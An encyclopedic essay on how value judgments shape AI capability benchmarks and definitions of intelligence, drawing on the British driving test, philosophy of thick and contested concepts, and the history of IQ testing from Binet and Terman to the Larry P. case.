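# Value judgments in AI capability benchmarks and definitions of intelligence

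## How a value judgment can enter a measurement

Value judgments in AI measurement are views about what is good or important that help determine how capable an AI system appears. Developers and outside evaluators compare AI systems mostly with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 mathematics problems scored by the percentage a system solves. People choose the tasks, decide which answers to accept and set how much each task counts. They have evidence for some of these choices, but for others they rely, knowingly or not, on opinions about which abilities matter most. Readers still tend to take the score as a plain fact about the system's "reasoning" or "intelligence". Researchers disagree about how much such opinions affect benchmarks and whether anyone could avoid them.

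### The parts of a test

A driving test has the same parts as an AI benchmark and is easier to picture. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs the test in Great Britain to find out whether a learner can drive safely. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so an examiner watches one drive and infers how safely the learner will drive in future. Psychologists call a quality that has to be inferred like this a *construct*. Typical constructs in AI are mathematical ability, coding ability and reasoning.

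Learners take a theory test before the drive. The first part has 50 multiple-choice questions, each of which is called an *item*. In the second part, learners watch videos and try to spot hazards on the road. Each part has a *threshold*, the lowest score that counts as a pass. The government's page *Pass mark and test result* lists the thresholds as 43 out of 50 for the questions and 44 out of 75 for the hazards.

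Each of the 50 questions is worth one point, so they all have the same *weight*, or share of the total. Adding up the points is an *aggregation rule*, a formula that turns several scores into one. Addition lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which statisticians call *compensability*. A learner who gets the first aid questions wrong can still pass by doing well on road signs. But points from one part of the test can't make up for a shortfall in the other, because learners have to pass both. Someone who scores 50 on the questions and 43 on the hazards fails with 93 points, while someone who scores 43 and 44 passes with 87.

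The on-road driving test gives faults very unequal weights. According to *Driving test faults and your result*, another government page, a learner passes with up to 15 "driving faults" but fails with a single "serious" fault, which is potentially dangerous, or a single "dangerous" fault, which puts somebody or something in actual danger. One serious fault therefore has the same effect on the result as 16 driving faults.

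DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking* defines a driving fault as a departure from the standard of "a safe and competent driver". Instead of a description like this, many other tests use a *reference group*, the people whose performance sets the standard. If DVSA passed every learner who drove as well as the average driver with ten years' experience, those experienced drivers would be the reference group, and the test would become harder or easier as their driving got better or worse.

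*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct, so it determines whether the final result can be trusted as a sign of safe driving. Researchers can look for evidence of it. *Cohort Study of Learner and Novice Drivers. Part 4* covered about 29,500 people who took the British test in 1988 and 1989, and examined whether the errors examiners recorded were associated with accidents in the drivers' first three years on the road.

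There is the same gap between an AI system's score and an ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose makers copied its items from a popular tutorial site. The scores barely change from one run to the next, but the best systems turn out to be the ones that had the site in their training data, so the scores reflect memory for particular solutions. Solving these problems therefore doesn't show that the systems can program.

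### Facts, conventions and value judgments

Test designers make dozens of choices. Some rest on a *factual assumption*, a claim that evidence could support or refute. Some follow an *arbitrary convention*, which picks one of several options that would serve equally well, such as Celsius over Fahrenheit. Others express a *value judgment*, a claim or choice whose support rests on what is good, important or worth having, and not on evidence or convention alone. A reader can tell them apart by asking what reasons could favour one option over another.

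In the eyesight check of the British driving test, a learner has to read a number plate from 20 metres. DVSA could state the distance as 65.6 feet without changing who passes, and the only reason to prefer metres is that other people use them. Moving the plate to 30 metres would fail some learners who can pass now. One reason for the move could be that drivers who can read a plate at 20 metres but not at 30 have more crashes, which is a factual claim that researchers could check. If they found slightly more crashes, somebody would still have to decide whether safer roads justify keeping people with weaker eyes from driving. That decision is a value judgment, because two people could disagree about it even if they agreed on the units and on all the evidence about crashes.

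DVSA openly made such a judgment when it decided to add questions on cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and defibrillators to the theory test from 2026. One asks how far to press down on the chest of an adult who is not breathing (5 to 6 centimetres). DVSA's *New theory test questions aim to boost cardiac arrest survival rate* gives factual reasons: more than 40,000 cardiac arrests happen outside hospital in the UK each year, fewer than one in ten people survive them, and drivers are often first on the scene. A critic could accept all of this and still object that chest compressions have nothing to do with driving. Mark Winn, the chief driving examiner, took the wider view that knowing what to do in an emergency is part of being "a safe and responsible driver". This is a disagreement about what makes a good driver, and it cannot be resolved with data on survival rates.

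Most choices draw on more than one kind of reason. The limit of 15 driving faults depends on facts about how well faults predict crashes and on a judgment about how many good drivers it is acceptable to turn away to keep one bad driver off the road. Together these might support a limit between 12 and 18, and the choice of 15 could be mere convention. So the question about reasons works better when asked about each reason separately than about the choice as a whole.

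### Where value judgments can enter

There are eight points, between the wish to measure something and the use of the result, at which a value judgment can enter.

1. The decision to measure at all. Somebody has to think that a quality matters enough to test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the model capabilities that concern regulators under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6 per cent went to models' tendency to make things up, and none to their ability to evade human oversight or to replicate themselves.
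2. The definition of the construct. "Safe driving" may or may not take in help for the injured.
3. The choice of tasks. City traffic and narrow country lanes favour different drivers. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, argue that nobody can test an AI system on every possible task, so the selection depends on which abilities people want such systems to have.
4. Grading. Suppose a learner pulls out of a junction and an approaching car has to slow down. If the learner looked but misjudged the distance, and nobody was at risk, examiners record a driving fault. If the learner did not look properly, they record a serious one. DVSA's scheme thus punishes inattention more heavily than a poor eye for distance.
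5. Aggregation. The weights and the formula determine how far a sharp eye for hazards can make up for ignorance of the rules.
6. The standard of comparison. A learner may look good beside other learners and poor beside experienced drivers. DVSA reminds examiners that people who retake the test after a ban usually drive quite differently from learners, and should not lose marks for it.
7. The evidence required. Before announcing that a learner is safe, or that an AI system can reason, somebody has to decide how much proof is enough.
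8. The use of the result. DVSA could attach a full licence to a pass, or a licence for daytime driving only.

Hardly anyone disputes that values guide the decision to measure and the use of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* follows the sociologist Max Weber in dividing research into choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis and applying the results, and philosophers mostly argue about the middle two. A government may test drivers because it wants fewer deaths, but neither that motive nor the licence awarded afterwards affects how many faults a learner commits. If values shape the evidence or the decision to accept a hypothesis, however, a person with other values has grounds to reject the finding.

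Many philosophers of science have therefore defended a value-free ideal, under which scientists try to keep moral, political and other "contextual" values out of how they gather and weigh evidence. The ideal allows "cognitive" values such as accuracy and simplicity, on the ground that they point towards the truth. The philosopher Helen Longino doubts that the two kinds of value can be separated so neatly. She thinks even a preference for simple theories can bring in social and political values.

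Specialists in educational testing have a similar dispute. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, separates the question of what a score means from the question of whether to use it. Even if an exam measures knowledge of biology very well, that alone is no reason to withhold a diploma from pupils who fail it. A test can also be worth using when it is less clear what its scores mean. *Hazard Perception and Prediction test* cites an estimate that the hazard part of the British theory test reduced some kinds of crash. That is a good reason to keep the hazard part, but weaker evidence that its scores measure skill at spotting hazards, since learners may have become safer by practising for the test. In Cizek's view, values still affect judgments about what a score means. Testers apply them when they choose which evidence to look for and how to weigh it, so equally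 qualified people can reach different conclusions.

A defender of neutral measurement has a good reply to several of the disputed points. Choosing tasks is much like choosing a research problem, and once the tasks, the grading and the formula are fixed, the score follows, whatever anyone values. That seems right about the score, but the name given to it may introduce a value judgment. "62 per cent on these 500 problems" is neutral in a way that "62 per cent on general intelligence" may not be, because the second name suggests that these problems are the ones that matter, and because "intelligence" may be a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates.

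### Two systems and three tasks

Facts are easiest to separate from choices when scores are aggregated, because the arithmetic is short. Suppose two AI systems take the same three tests, each scored out of 100.

| | Programming | Algebra | Geometry | Average, equal weights | Average, weights of 50, 25 and 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 67.5 |
| System B | 60 | 65 | 60 | 61.7 | 61.25 |

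Once the items and the grading are fixed, the six test scores are facts. It is also a fact that B leads under equal weights and A leads when programming counts for half. The scores alone do not determine which system is better overall, because that depends on the weights, and a small change in them can reverse the ranking. If algebra and geometry share the remainder equally, A overtakes B once programming counts for more than about 36.8 per cent of the total, compared with 33.3 per cent under equal weights.

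The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for statisticians who combine many figures about a country into one index, states that "weights are essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them. By this account, equal weighting isn't neutral either, because it treats all the components as worth the same. The handbook also warns that equal weights on single items can produce unequal weights on the groups they belong to. Here, equal weights on the three tests give mathematics two thirds of the total, since algebra and geometry both belong to it. Equal weights on the two subjects give programming 50 per cent and each mathematics test 25 per cent. Both schemes use equal weights, but they rank different systems first.

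The formula matters as well as the weights. An evaluator who thinks a low score should reduce the overall result more can use the geometric mean, which here means multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root. A then gets 56.5 and B gets 61.6, so B's lead grows from 1.7 points to about 5. An evaluator who requires at least 50 on every test, much as DVSA requires a pass in both parts of the theory test, would reject A for its algebra score whatever the weights.

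The OECD's sentence about weights is probably slightly too strong. A company that knows its work is half programming, a quarter algebra and a quarter geometry has a factual reason to weight the tests in those proportions. The value judgment then lies in choosing whose work the score should serve, which a ranking of "the most capable systems" usually doesn't specify. The weights also don't always affect the order. If A had beaten B on all three tests, any set of positive weights would have put A ahead.

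A value judgment is hidden when nobody has declared it, whether or not anyone meant to conceal it. A researcher who takes a plain average out of habit may never notice that there was a choice to make. Benchmark makers leave a good deal undeclared. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half relied on a contested definition of the construct or gave none, and slightly under half offered no argument or evidence that they measured it. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance that begins with defining what an evaluation is for. NIST wrote in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

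Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li want benchmark makers to document the values behind their choices, much as DVSA published its reasons for the CPR questions and so gave critics specific reasons to dispute. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results item by item, which would help even when the makers don't explain their choices. A reader who cares mostly about algebra can work out a new ranking in a minute from the six scores in the table, but not from the totals alone, 60 and 61.7, because those are already combined using someone else's weights.

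## Whether intelligence is a descriptive or an evaluative concept

Calling a colleague intelligent describes what the colleague can do, and is usually also a compliment. Philosophers disagree about whether the compliment is part of the word's meaning. If it is, a tester makes a value judgment just by labelling a score "intelligence". Otherwise, "intelligent" could be a purely descriptive word like "tall", for a quality that many people happen to like having.

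### Thick concepts

Words of approval and disapproval differ in how much information they carry. A listener who hears only that someone acted wrongly doesn't know whether it was a theft or a broken promise, while "treacherous" or "brutal" narrows it down a good deal. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called these more specific concepts "thick" and described their use as both "world-guided and action-guiding". The facts determine whether a soldier who left his post was a coward, so people can get it wrong. If leaving would be cowardly, that is normally a reason to stay.

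The philosopher R. M. Hare explained this double role by separating a thick word into two parts, a neutral description of an act and an instruction that one ought not to do acts of that kind. On this view, anyone could drop the instruction and keep a neutral word for exactly the same acts. Williams saw no reason to think such a word must exist. People extend a concept to new cases by following the interest it serves, and someone who couldn't see that interest might not know which new cases belong. An anthropologist can learn to predict how a community uses a concept without sharing its values, but only by imagining what the community cares about.

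Hilary Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, tried Hare's method on the word "cruel". The obvious neutral description, "causing deep suffering", covers surgeons who caused terrible pain before there were anaesthetics, though most of them weren't cruel. It also misses some cruel acts. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop the gift from developing may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. Putnam added that "deep suffering" isn't neutral, since it means more than a lot of pain.

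Neither philosopher thought such judgments were just opinions. Williams held that people who apply their thick concepts carefully can know that what they say is true. If intelligence is a thick concept, "this system is intelligent" can still be true or false, and evidence can count for or against it. But what people value would partly explain why some abilities count towards intelligence and others don't.

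### From IQ research to AI benchmarks

Elizabeth Anderson, a feminist philosopher of science, argues in *Situated knowledge and the interplay of value judgments and evidence* (2002) that science neither is nor should be neutral among social and political values. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li build on that article to explain what it implies for IQ. Definitions of intelligence vary between cultures, and experts within one culture disagree about which abilities to include. Anderson thinks this is because ethical values and interests help determine what counts as intelligence. Psychologists also defend IQ tests by showing that the scores predict outcomes "that people deem important", such as success at school and work, so values affect both the definition of intelligence and the evidence for the tests.

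Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, gives a more exact account of what happens when a scientific finding involves a thick concept. She calls a hypothesis *mixed* if it is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential (concerning what is good for a person), political or aesthetic value judgment. An example is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Some psychologists measure well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, some as satisfaction with life and others as good functioning, and choosing one of these measures means taking a view about what makes a life go well.

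The choice of definition also limits what researchers can find. Alexandrova points out that psychologists who use life-satisfaction questionnaires can't discover a person who is doing well but complains all the time, and those who measure only pleasant feelings can't discover a tortured artist whose life is going well. The claim that larger models are more intelligent has the same structure as claims about well-being if its definition of "intelligent" presupposes a view about which abilities are worth having. For example, a tester who defines intelligence by written problems can't discover a system that is intelligent only in manual tasks.

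Alexandrova considers mixed claims legitimate, because the data can still contradict them once researchers have settled on a measure. She worries about researchers who don't notice the value judgment they have made ("inattention"), or who apply a definition to people with good reason to reject it ("imposition").

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li apply the argument to machine learning. They limit it to intelligence as a matter of degree, as in "more intelligent than last year's model", and leave aside "artificial intelligence" as the name of a field. In their account, a benchmark conveys both facts about how systems perform and an evaluation of which did better. They contrast two benchmarks for language models. SuperGLUE averages eight language tasks into a single score, presented as a measure of progress towards general-purpose language understanding. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models)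 states openly that its tasks were chosen for their social importance, includes the detection of toxic language, and reports several measures side by side.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li find a second value judgment in deciding what a benchmark score should predict. Many researchers test a system on examples held back from the dataset it was trained on, which shows little about how it will do elsewhere. Researchers who want to predict that have to decide where else the system should succeed. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask, for instance, how much it matters if a benchmark favours American English. They also warn that benchmarks can become self-fulfilling. Nobody knows how well Bayesian models, an alternative to neural networks, would perform with the same money and engineering effort, and benchmarks that suit neural networks help keep the money going to neural networks.

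It seems hasty to treat every ranking as an evaluation, since a list of mountains by height ranks them without praising any. The argument about incentives is stronger. Listing mountains doesn't change their height, but developers build systems to score well on benchmarks, so anyone who selects the tasks influences which abilities future systems will have.

Put step by step, the case for treating measures of intelligence as value-laden is this:

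1. To count an ability as part of intelligence is to rate it worth having.
2. A science of intelligence inherits the boundary that people draw in this way between abilities that belong to intelligence and abilities that don't.
3. No value-free fact fixes where the boundary lies.

So measures of intelligence rest on value judgments.

### Whether "intelligent" is a word of praise

Any praise the word "intelligent" carries is not praise for the whole person. A detective pursuing a swindler who has defrauded pensioners and evaded the police for ten years may call him highly intelligent and wish he were less so. Putnam observed that nobody can call a man both very cruel and good without explaining what they mean. Calling a man very intelligent and thoroughly bad needs no such explanation.

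A supporter of the first premise can answer that the detective rates the ability highly but deplores how the swindler uses it. Putnam similarly says that a rude act can be right when the other person deserved it, even though there is still something to be said against rudeness. But this answer works equally well for physical strength. Strength is worth having and a burglar can misuse it, but doctors measure grip strength in kilograms, and nobody thinks "strong" is a thick concept for those reasons. People can value a quality without that value judgment being part of the concept.

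Pekka Väyrynen (2025) sets out a more general version of this doubt in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance*. On the "pragmatic" view that Väyrynen has defended, a word like "cruel" has a purely descriptive meaning, and listeners infer the disapproval from how people normally use it. One reason to prefer this view is Grice's Razor, the principle that we needn't build an evaluation into a word's meaning if general facts about conversation already explain why listeners hear it. One test is whether a speaker can set the evaluation aside. Some people find nothing wrong with saying that Isolde, whether or not this is a good thing, "can be truthfully and neutrally described as being chaste". The same sentence sounds even more natural when it describes the swindler as "intelligent", which suggests that if "chaste" isn't evaluative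 in its meaning, "intelligent" isn't either.

Väyrynen also answers Putnam's example of the surgeons. It may be impossible to say what all creatures' pains have in common without using the word "pain", but that doesn't make "pain" an evaluative word. The failure to find a neutral paraphrase for "cruel" is therefore weak evidence that "cruel" is evaluative. "Painful" also depends on both how intense a pain is and how long it lasts, which speakers combine differently in different contexts. "Intelligent" may work the same way, combining speed, memory and range of knowledge.

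The first premise is probably false as a claim about what the word means. A weaker claim, that people have drawn the boundary of intelligence partly according to which abilities they value, would be enough for the rest of the argument, but it is a claim about history and psychology and needs evidence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) traces the disputes over the definition of intelligence to its value-laden character, much as Anderson does. But disagreement alone is weak evidence. Astronomers disagreed about whether Pluto was a planet, though hardly any of them had a moral stake in the answer. If intelligence has many components and there is no agreed way to combine them, experts would disagree about it even if they all valued the same things.

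### Replacing the word with a technical term

Scientists don't have to accept the boundaries of everyday words. Biologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish. Researchers who study thick concepts often try to do the same. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite two psychologists, Warne and Burningham, who want their colleagues to study *g*, a statistical factor common to scores on many mental tests, to avoid having to settle what "intelligence" covers. An AI developer could likewise drop the word and report only the share of problems solved.

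The usual reply is that a technical term for intelligence becomes evaluative again as soon as anyone uses the results. *On IQ and Other Sciencey Descriptions of Minds* (Curry, 2025) examines how people use concepts from scientific psychology in their ordinary talk about one another. A psychologist may write only about *g* in a journal article, but parents and employers who read about it will want to know who is clever, and the term then takes on the associations it was supposed to avoid.

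*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) defines "True Intelligence" by five conditions on an AI system's architecture. The paper concedes that the name is evaluative, since it implies that other systems are not truly intelligent, and claims neutrality only for the conditions. Each condition may be neutral on its own, because whether a system has a certain component is a factual question. It doesn't follow that there is a neutral reason to group these five under this name. A name such as "Type 5 architecture" would have described the same systems with less suggestion that they are desirable.

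Still, the reply doesn't establish as much as its supporters need. How an audience talks about a result doesn't change the measurement, just as calling a patient's blood pressure "dangerous" doesn't change the reading. The second premise holds for research that people present as being about intelligence, or defend on the ground that intelligence matters. It fails for a psychologist who studies *g* and makes no claim about anything else. AI developers could also limit their claims to what they measure, but a company that advertises its model as the most intelligent in the world hasn't done so.

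### Whether facts could fix the boundary

Ernest Nagel gives the classic defence of neutral social science in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, part of *The Structure of Science* (1961). He distinguishes two things that people call value judgments, using anaemia as the example. A physiologist who decides that an animal is anaemic, by comparing its red blood cells with what is normal for the species, makes a *characterizing* judgment, which estimates how far a case fits a recognised type. A physiologist who adds that anaemia is a bad condition to be in makes an *appraising* judgment, which expresses approval or disapproval. One can characterize without appraising, but appraising depends on characterizing, because nobody can regret that an animal is anaemic without first judging that it is.

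Nagel admits that social scientists who call an act "cruel" or "mercenary" are usually characterizing and appraising it at once. Physicists also do both when they call a pump inefficient. In each case, he thinks it is possible in principle to separate the two judgments, even if the result is clumsy to read. For AI, the characterizing judgment might be that system A solves more unfamiliar puzzles than system B, and the appraising judgment might be that solving unfamiliar puzzles is what matters most in a mind.

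Alexandrova considers making every finding conditional: "if intelligence means solving unfamiliar puzzles, A is more intelligent than B". Somebody still has to choose the definition. Researchers could adopt the definition used by the community they study, but its members disagree. They could investigate every definition, but there are too many. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers or the public. Alexandrova objects that value questions keep coming up in the details of a study after the main definition is settled, and that scientists often know things that help to answer them.

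Holroyd (2023), in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, accepts that choosing a definition remains a value judgment but still recommends stating findings conditionally. Suppose an economist asks people which social class they belong to and finds that class predicts savings. A colleague who defines class by occupation might borrow the result by mistake. Adding "if class means self-identification" to the finding makes that mistake less likely and gives other researchers an obvious next study to do. It seems right to separate the finding from the definition in this way. Nagel shows that a finding can be factual once the definition is in place, but the third premise is about the definition.

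Physiologists also have a biological reason to group anaemic animals together, because a shortage of red cells makes an animal worse at keeping its temperature steady. Intelligence may or may not have an equally good basis in nature. Philosophers call a grouping that exists whatever anyone thinks of it a *natural kind*. Gold is the standard example. People have prized it for thousands of years, but what counts as gold depends only on atomic number. If intelligence is also a natural kind, the third premise is false, however much people admire intelligence.

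Intelligence could also be like jade, a category that reflects human interests rather than a single natural kind. Carvers prized two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and used one name for both.

Octopuses give some support to the idea that intelligence is a natural kind. They can learn to open jars, though their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. They also match their skin to the seabed almost instantly, but hardly anyone counts that as intelligence. This distinction has a factual basis, since opening a jar takes learning and camouflage seems to be mostly inborn. So perhaps the kind is flexible learning, whatever sort of brain produces it.

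It is harder to say whether a chess engine is intelligent. It beats every human player, but it can do nothing else, and a typical engine learns nothing from a game it has just lost. The engine has almost no intelligence if the word means flexible learning, but a great deal if it means expert performance. Many people used to see strong chess as a sign of a powerful mind and changed their view once computers won. What they said about chess fits two explanations. They may have learned that playing chess well doesn't take the general ability they had assumed, which would be a factual discovery, or they may have changed the definition to keep the word for things that people still did better.

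One task in a common human intelligence test is to listen to a string of digits and repeat it. A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display holds ten digits perfectly, but nobody calls it intelligent for that. The best explanation is that the task is only an indicator of intelligence. A good memory for digits tends to accompany other mental abilities in people, but not in a calculator. This explanation requires no value judgment, and it is also a reason for caution when giving machines tests designed for people.

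*Extended Intelligence* (2022) discusses Otto, a character from a well-known thought experiment who has a failing memory and finds his way around with the help of a notebook. He can navigate without it, but less well. The paper concludes that intelligence belongs to an agent in a context, not to the agent alone. The facts then do not seem to settle which score is Otto's. A doctor checking for dementia will take the notebook away, while an employer who needs parcels delivered will let him keep it, even though they can agree on everything he does in both conditions. Evaluators face the same choice when they decide whether an AI system may search the web during a test.

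These cases weaken the third premise but don't refute it. Flexible learning is a serious candidate for a natural kind, and it distinguishes the octopus from the calculator without relying on value judgments. It doesn't settle how to treat the notebook, or how much credit to give for knowledge that a system already has. Williams offers a test for such questions. In science, if everyone came to agree on an answer, the best explanation could be that the answer represents how things are. Chemists' agreement about gold easily passes this test. If AI researchers all agreed on a definition of intelligence tomorrow, it would be hard to tell whether they had discovered something or had come to want the same kind of machine.

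### Whether the dispute could ever end

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some disputes over the proper use of a word, such as "art" or "democracy", go on indefinitely even though every side has respectable reasons. He listed seven conditions for a concept to be essentially contested, and intelligence meets some much better than others.

| Gallie's condition | Does intelligence meet it? |
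|---|---|
| The concept credits someone with a valued achievement | Partly: people value intelligence, but it is more an ability than an achievement, and the praise may not belong to the meaning |
| The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole | Yes: memory, reasoning and learning, among others |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes |
| The achievement can change in ways that nobody can predict | Yes: computers changed how people think about chess and arithmetic |
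| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and defends its own against theirs | Yes among researchers, less so in everyday talk |
| All sides trace their use back to an exemplar whose authority they accept | Doubtful |
| Continued competition plausibly helps to keep up or improve on what the exemplar achieved | Unclear |

Gallie added the last two conditions to distinguish a real contest from a confusion in which people use one word for different things. Rival schools of painters can look back to the same old masters and argue about who continues their work. The human mind is the closest thing to a shared exemplar for intelligence, and many AI researchers treat it as one. Others think a machine could be highly intelligent without resembling a person at all, so they don't accept the human mind as the exemplar.

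Intelligence is therefore a contested concept but probably not an essentially contested one, and some of the dispute over it may be the kind of confusion that Gallie wanted to exclude. Clearer language can reduce such confusion. Mineralogists, for example, gave the two kinds of jade separate names. AI researchers could likewise use separate names for the ability to learn new tasks and the possession of expert knowledge, and report a score for each. They would still disagree about which one deserves more money and effort, but they could argue about that openly without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

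## Intelligence in human testing: who sets the questions and what counts as fair

Psychologists started testing intelligence before defining it because schools needed to find pupils who were falling behind. Much of Europe had made primary education free and compulsory, so teachers had to teach every child in the district. *DeSanctis vs Binet tests* (2022) connects this change with the first well-developed intelligence tests, which Alfred Binet in France and Sante De Sanctis in Italy presented in 1905. Both men hoped to help poor children and children with mental problems learn. Later testers used questions like Binet's for very different purposes.

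### From Binet's scale to Terman's

In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), Binet and his collaborator Théodore Simon proposed only to find out whether a child was "normal or retarded" on the day of the examination, and declined to predict whether the child would improve. Their scale was a series of short tasks of increasing difficulty. In the first, the examiner moved a lighted match to see whether the child's eyes followed it. In the fourth, the examiner offered chocolate and a cube of wood to see whether the child could tell which was food. No task required reading or writing, because Binet didn't want to mistake poor schooling for low intelligence.

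Binet chose tasks that tested judgment, or good sense, because a lack of it is "of the utmost importance for practical life". He acknowledged that almost everything the mind does could count as intelligence, including sensation. The English scientist Francis Galton, for example, had thought intelligence depended on sharp senses (Minton, 1998). To support his choice, Binet pointed to Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf but very intelligent. He had also examined a girl with a far better memory than his own, and still classed her as an "imbecile", then a clinical term. But these cases persuade only someone who already agrees that Keller was intelligent and the girl wasn't. Binet's choice is a value judgment because it rests on what matters in practical life, and it is a sensible one for a school deciding who needs help.

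Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, published the Stanford-Binet, his American revision of Binet's test, in 1916. He wanted to rank the whole population. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Lewis Madison Terman (1877–1956)* describes his belief that intelligence was fixed and inherited, and his support for efforts to control who had children. In *Larry P. v. Riles*, federal judge Peckham (1979) quotes Terman's prediction that tests would bring tens of thousands of low scorers under "the surveillance and protection of society" and so reduce their reproduction. Terman thought many low scorers belonged in separate classes with practical lessons. He also wrote that low intelligence was very common among Black and Mexican families and seemed to be racial, although he had set his norms using only white Californians (1,000 children and 400 adults).

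Binet had deliberately left open the factual question of whether a child's score at eight fixes what the child can learn by eighteen. Peckham quotes Binet's protest against the "brutal pessimism" of people who thought the score could not change. Evidence that intelligence was inherited wouldn't have settled whether low scorers should have children, because that is a value question.

The threshold for low intelligence has also moved. Modern IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 15. Designers choose questions so that the scores form a bell curve, which puts about 2 per cent of people below 70 and about 15 per cent below 85. In 1961 the American Association of Mental Deficiency counted anyone more than one standard deviation below average as having subaverage intellectual functioning, part of its definition of retardation, but in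 1973 it changed the cutoff to two. Peckham notes that the new definition alone reduced the share of Americans who could be called retarded from about 15 per cent to 2 per cent.

### The Army tests and Boring's definition

During the First World War, Terman and other psychologists tested about 1.7 million American recruits. Men who could read English took a written test called Alpha. One multiple-choice item asked whether Crisco, a brand of cooking fat, was a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food product. Another asked what the baseball player Christy Mathewson was famous for. Other recruits took a picture test, Beta, in which they had to draw what was missing from a scene, such as the net on a tennis court.

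The psychologists presented the results as a measure of native intelligence. A reasonable argument for such questions is that, among people with the same chance to learn facts, faster learners will tend to know more of them. But a farm worker who had arrived from Sicily a year earlier hadn't had the same chance to learn about Crisco, so his answer mainly showed how long he had been in the country.

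History Matters, a website on American history, credits the Army programme with giving psychology new credibility and setting off a public argument about democracy. The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the tests in six magazine essays. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that numbers make an intelligence test look like a ruler, although people had learned to isolate length from other qualities and hadn't done so for intelligence. Lippmann (1922), in *The Reliability Of Intelligence Tests*, imagined asking two football coaches, a boxing promoter and a golf writer to design a one-hour test of every man's true athletic capacity for his whole career. The committee would have to decide how many points to give a fast sprint compared with a steady putt, and a committee of swimmers would decide differently.

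The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote the best-known sentence of this period in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923): "Intelligence is what the tests test." He was mostly defending the tests against people who read too much into them, though *Unsocial Intelligence* lists the sentence among the criticisms of IQ as circular. Boring called the definition narrow and meant it as a starting point, to be extended as researchers found out which other abilities went with high scores. He also wished psychologists had picked a more technical word than "intelligence".

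Boring kept to the narrow meaning fairly consistently. When some competent Army surgeons scored low, he saw no reason to doubt their value to the Army. Newspapers were alarmed that the average American had a "mental age" of 14. He replied that scores stop rising at about that age, and that by the same reasoning Americans were "a nation of twenty-year-olds" in height. Some complained that timed tests penalise slow, careful people. He answered that such people have less of what the tests measure, which he compared to power in physics, and that careful work is a different ability. This answer is fair as long as nobody treats the score as a measure of the whole mind.

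Boring's definition doesn't explain which tests should count as intelligence tests. He pointed out that people who do well on one tend to do well on others, which he put down to a common factor (the subject of the next section). That is evidence that the existing tests have something in common, but somebody had to choose them first. Gloria Powell, a witness in the *Larry P.* trial, had tried an American test in Uganda. Children who did very well at school there did badly on its mazes and blocks. They did much better than American children when the researchers asked them to sort kernels of rice and corn by kind and size, so an intelligence test first developed in Uganda might have started with tasks like that.

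### Equal averages for boys and girls

By the time Terman and his colleague Maud Merrill revised the Stanford-Binet in 1937, testers were giving it to about 250,000 people a year, according to Time. Peckham's summary of testimony by the psychologist Leon Kamin states that Terman and Merrill reported dropping some items on which boys and girls differed grossly. They kept others that favoured one sex, but balanced them so that both sexes would average 100.

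Suppose ten trial items on an intelligence test favour boys by 10 percentage points each and ten favour girls by the same amount. A test with all 20 gives equal averages. If the designer drops five of the items that favour girls, boys lead by half an item on average. Dropping five of the items that favour boys instead would put girls ahead. Equal averages on the finished test therefore don't show that the sexes are equally intelligent, because the designers chose the items to make the averages equal.

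Terman and Merrill made no such adjustment for race or social class, and according to testimony at the trial, no testing company had ever tried one for race. Kamin attributed this to the test makers' assuming from the start that the sexes were equal in intelligence, but not that races or classes were. In the 1970s publishers added Black children to the samples that set the norms, but they changed few of the questions. Including a lower-scoring group lowered the average that counts as 100, which raised white children's scores by two or three points and left the difference between the groups in place.

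Evidence could in principle justify treating sex differently from class. Terman had some evidence on sex. In his 1916 data, girls were ahead by only two or three points at most ages up to 13. If other evidence suggests that two groups are about equal, a large difference on one item probably comes from something other than intelligence, such as boys' greater experience with tools. Terman had no comparable evidence that rich and poor children were equal, but that didn't show they were unequal, especially when their schools and homes differed so much.

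Predictive accuracy is a stronger reason for keeping the score gap between poor and richer children, but it can't be the whole reason for balancing boys' and girls' scores. Poor children do worse at school on average, so removing the gap would make a test less accurate at predicting school results. Girls usually get better grades than boys, so a designer who cared only about predicting grades would have let girls score higher.

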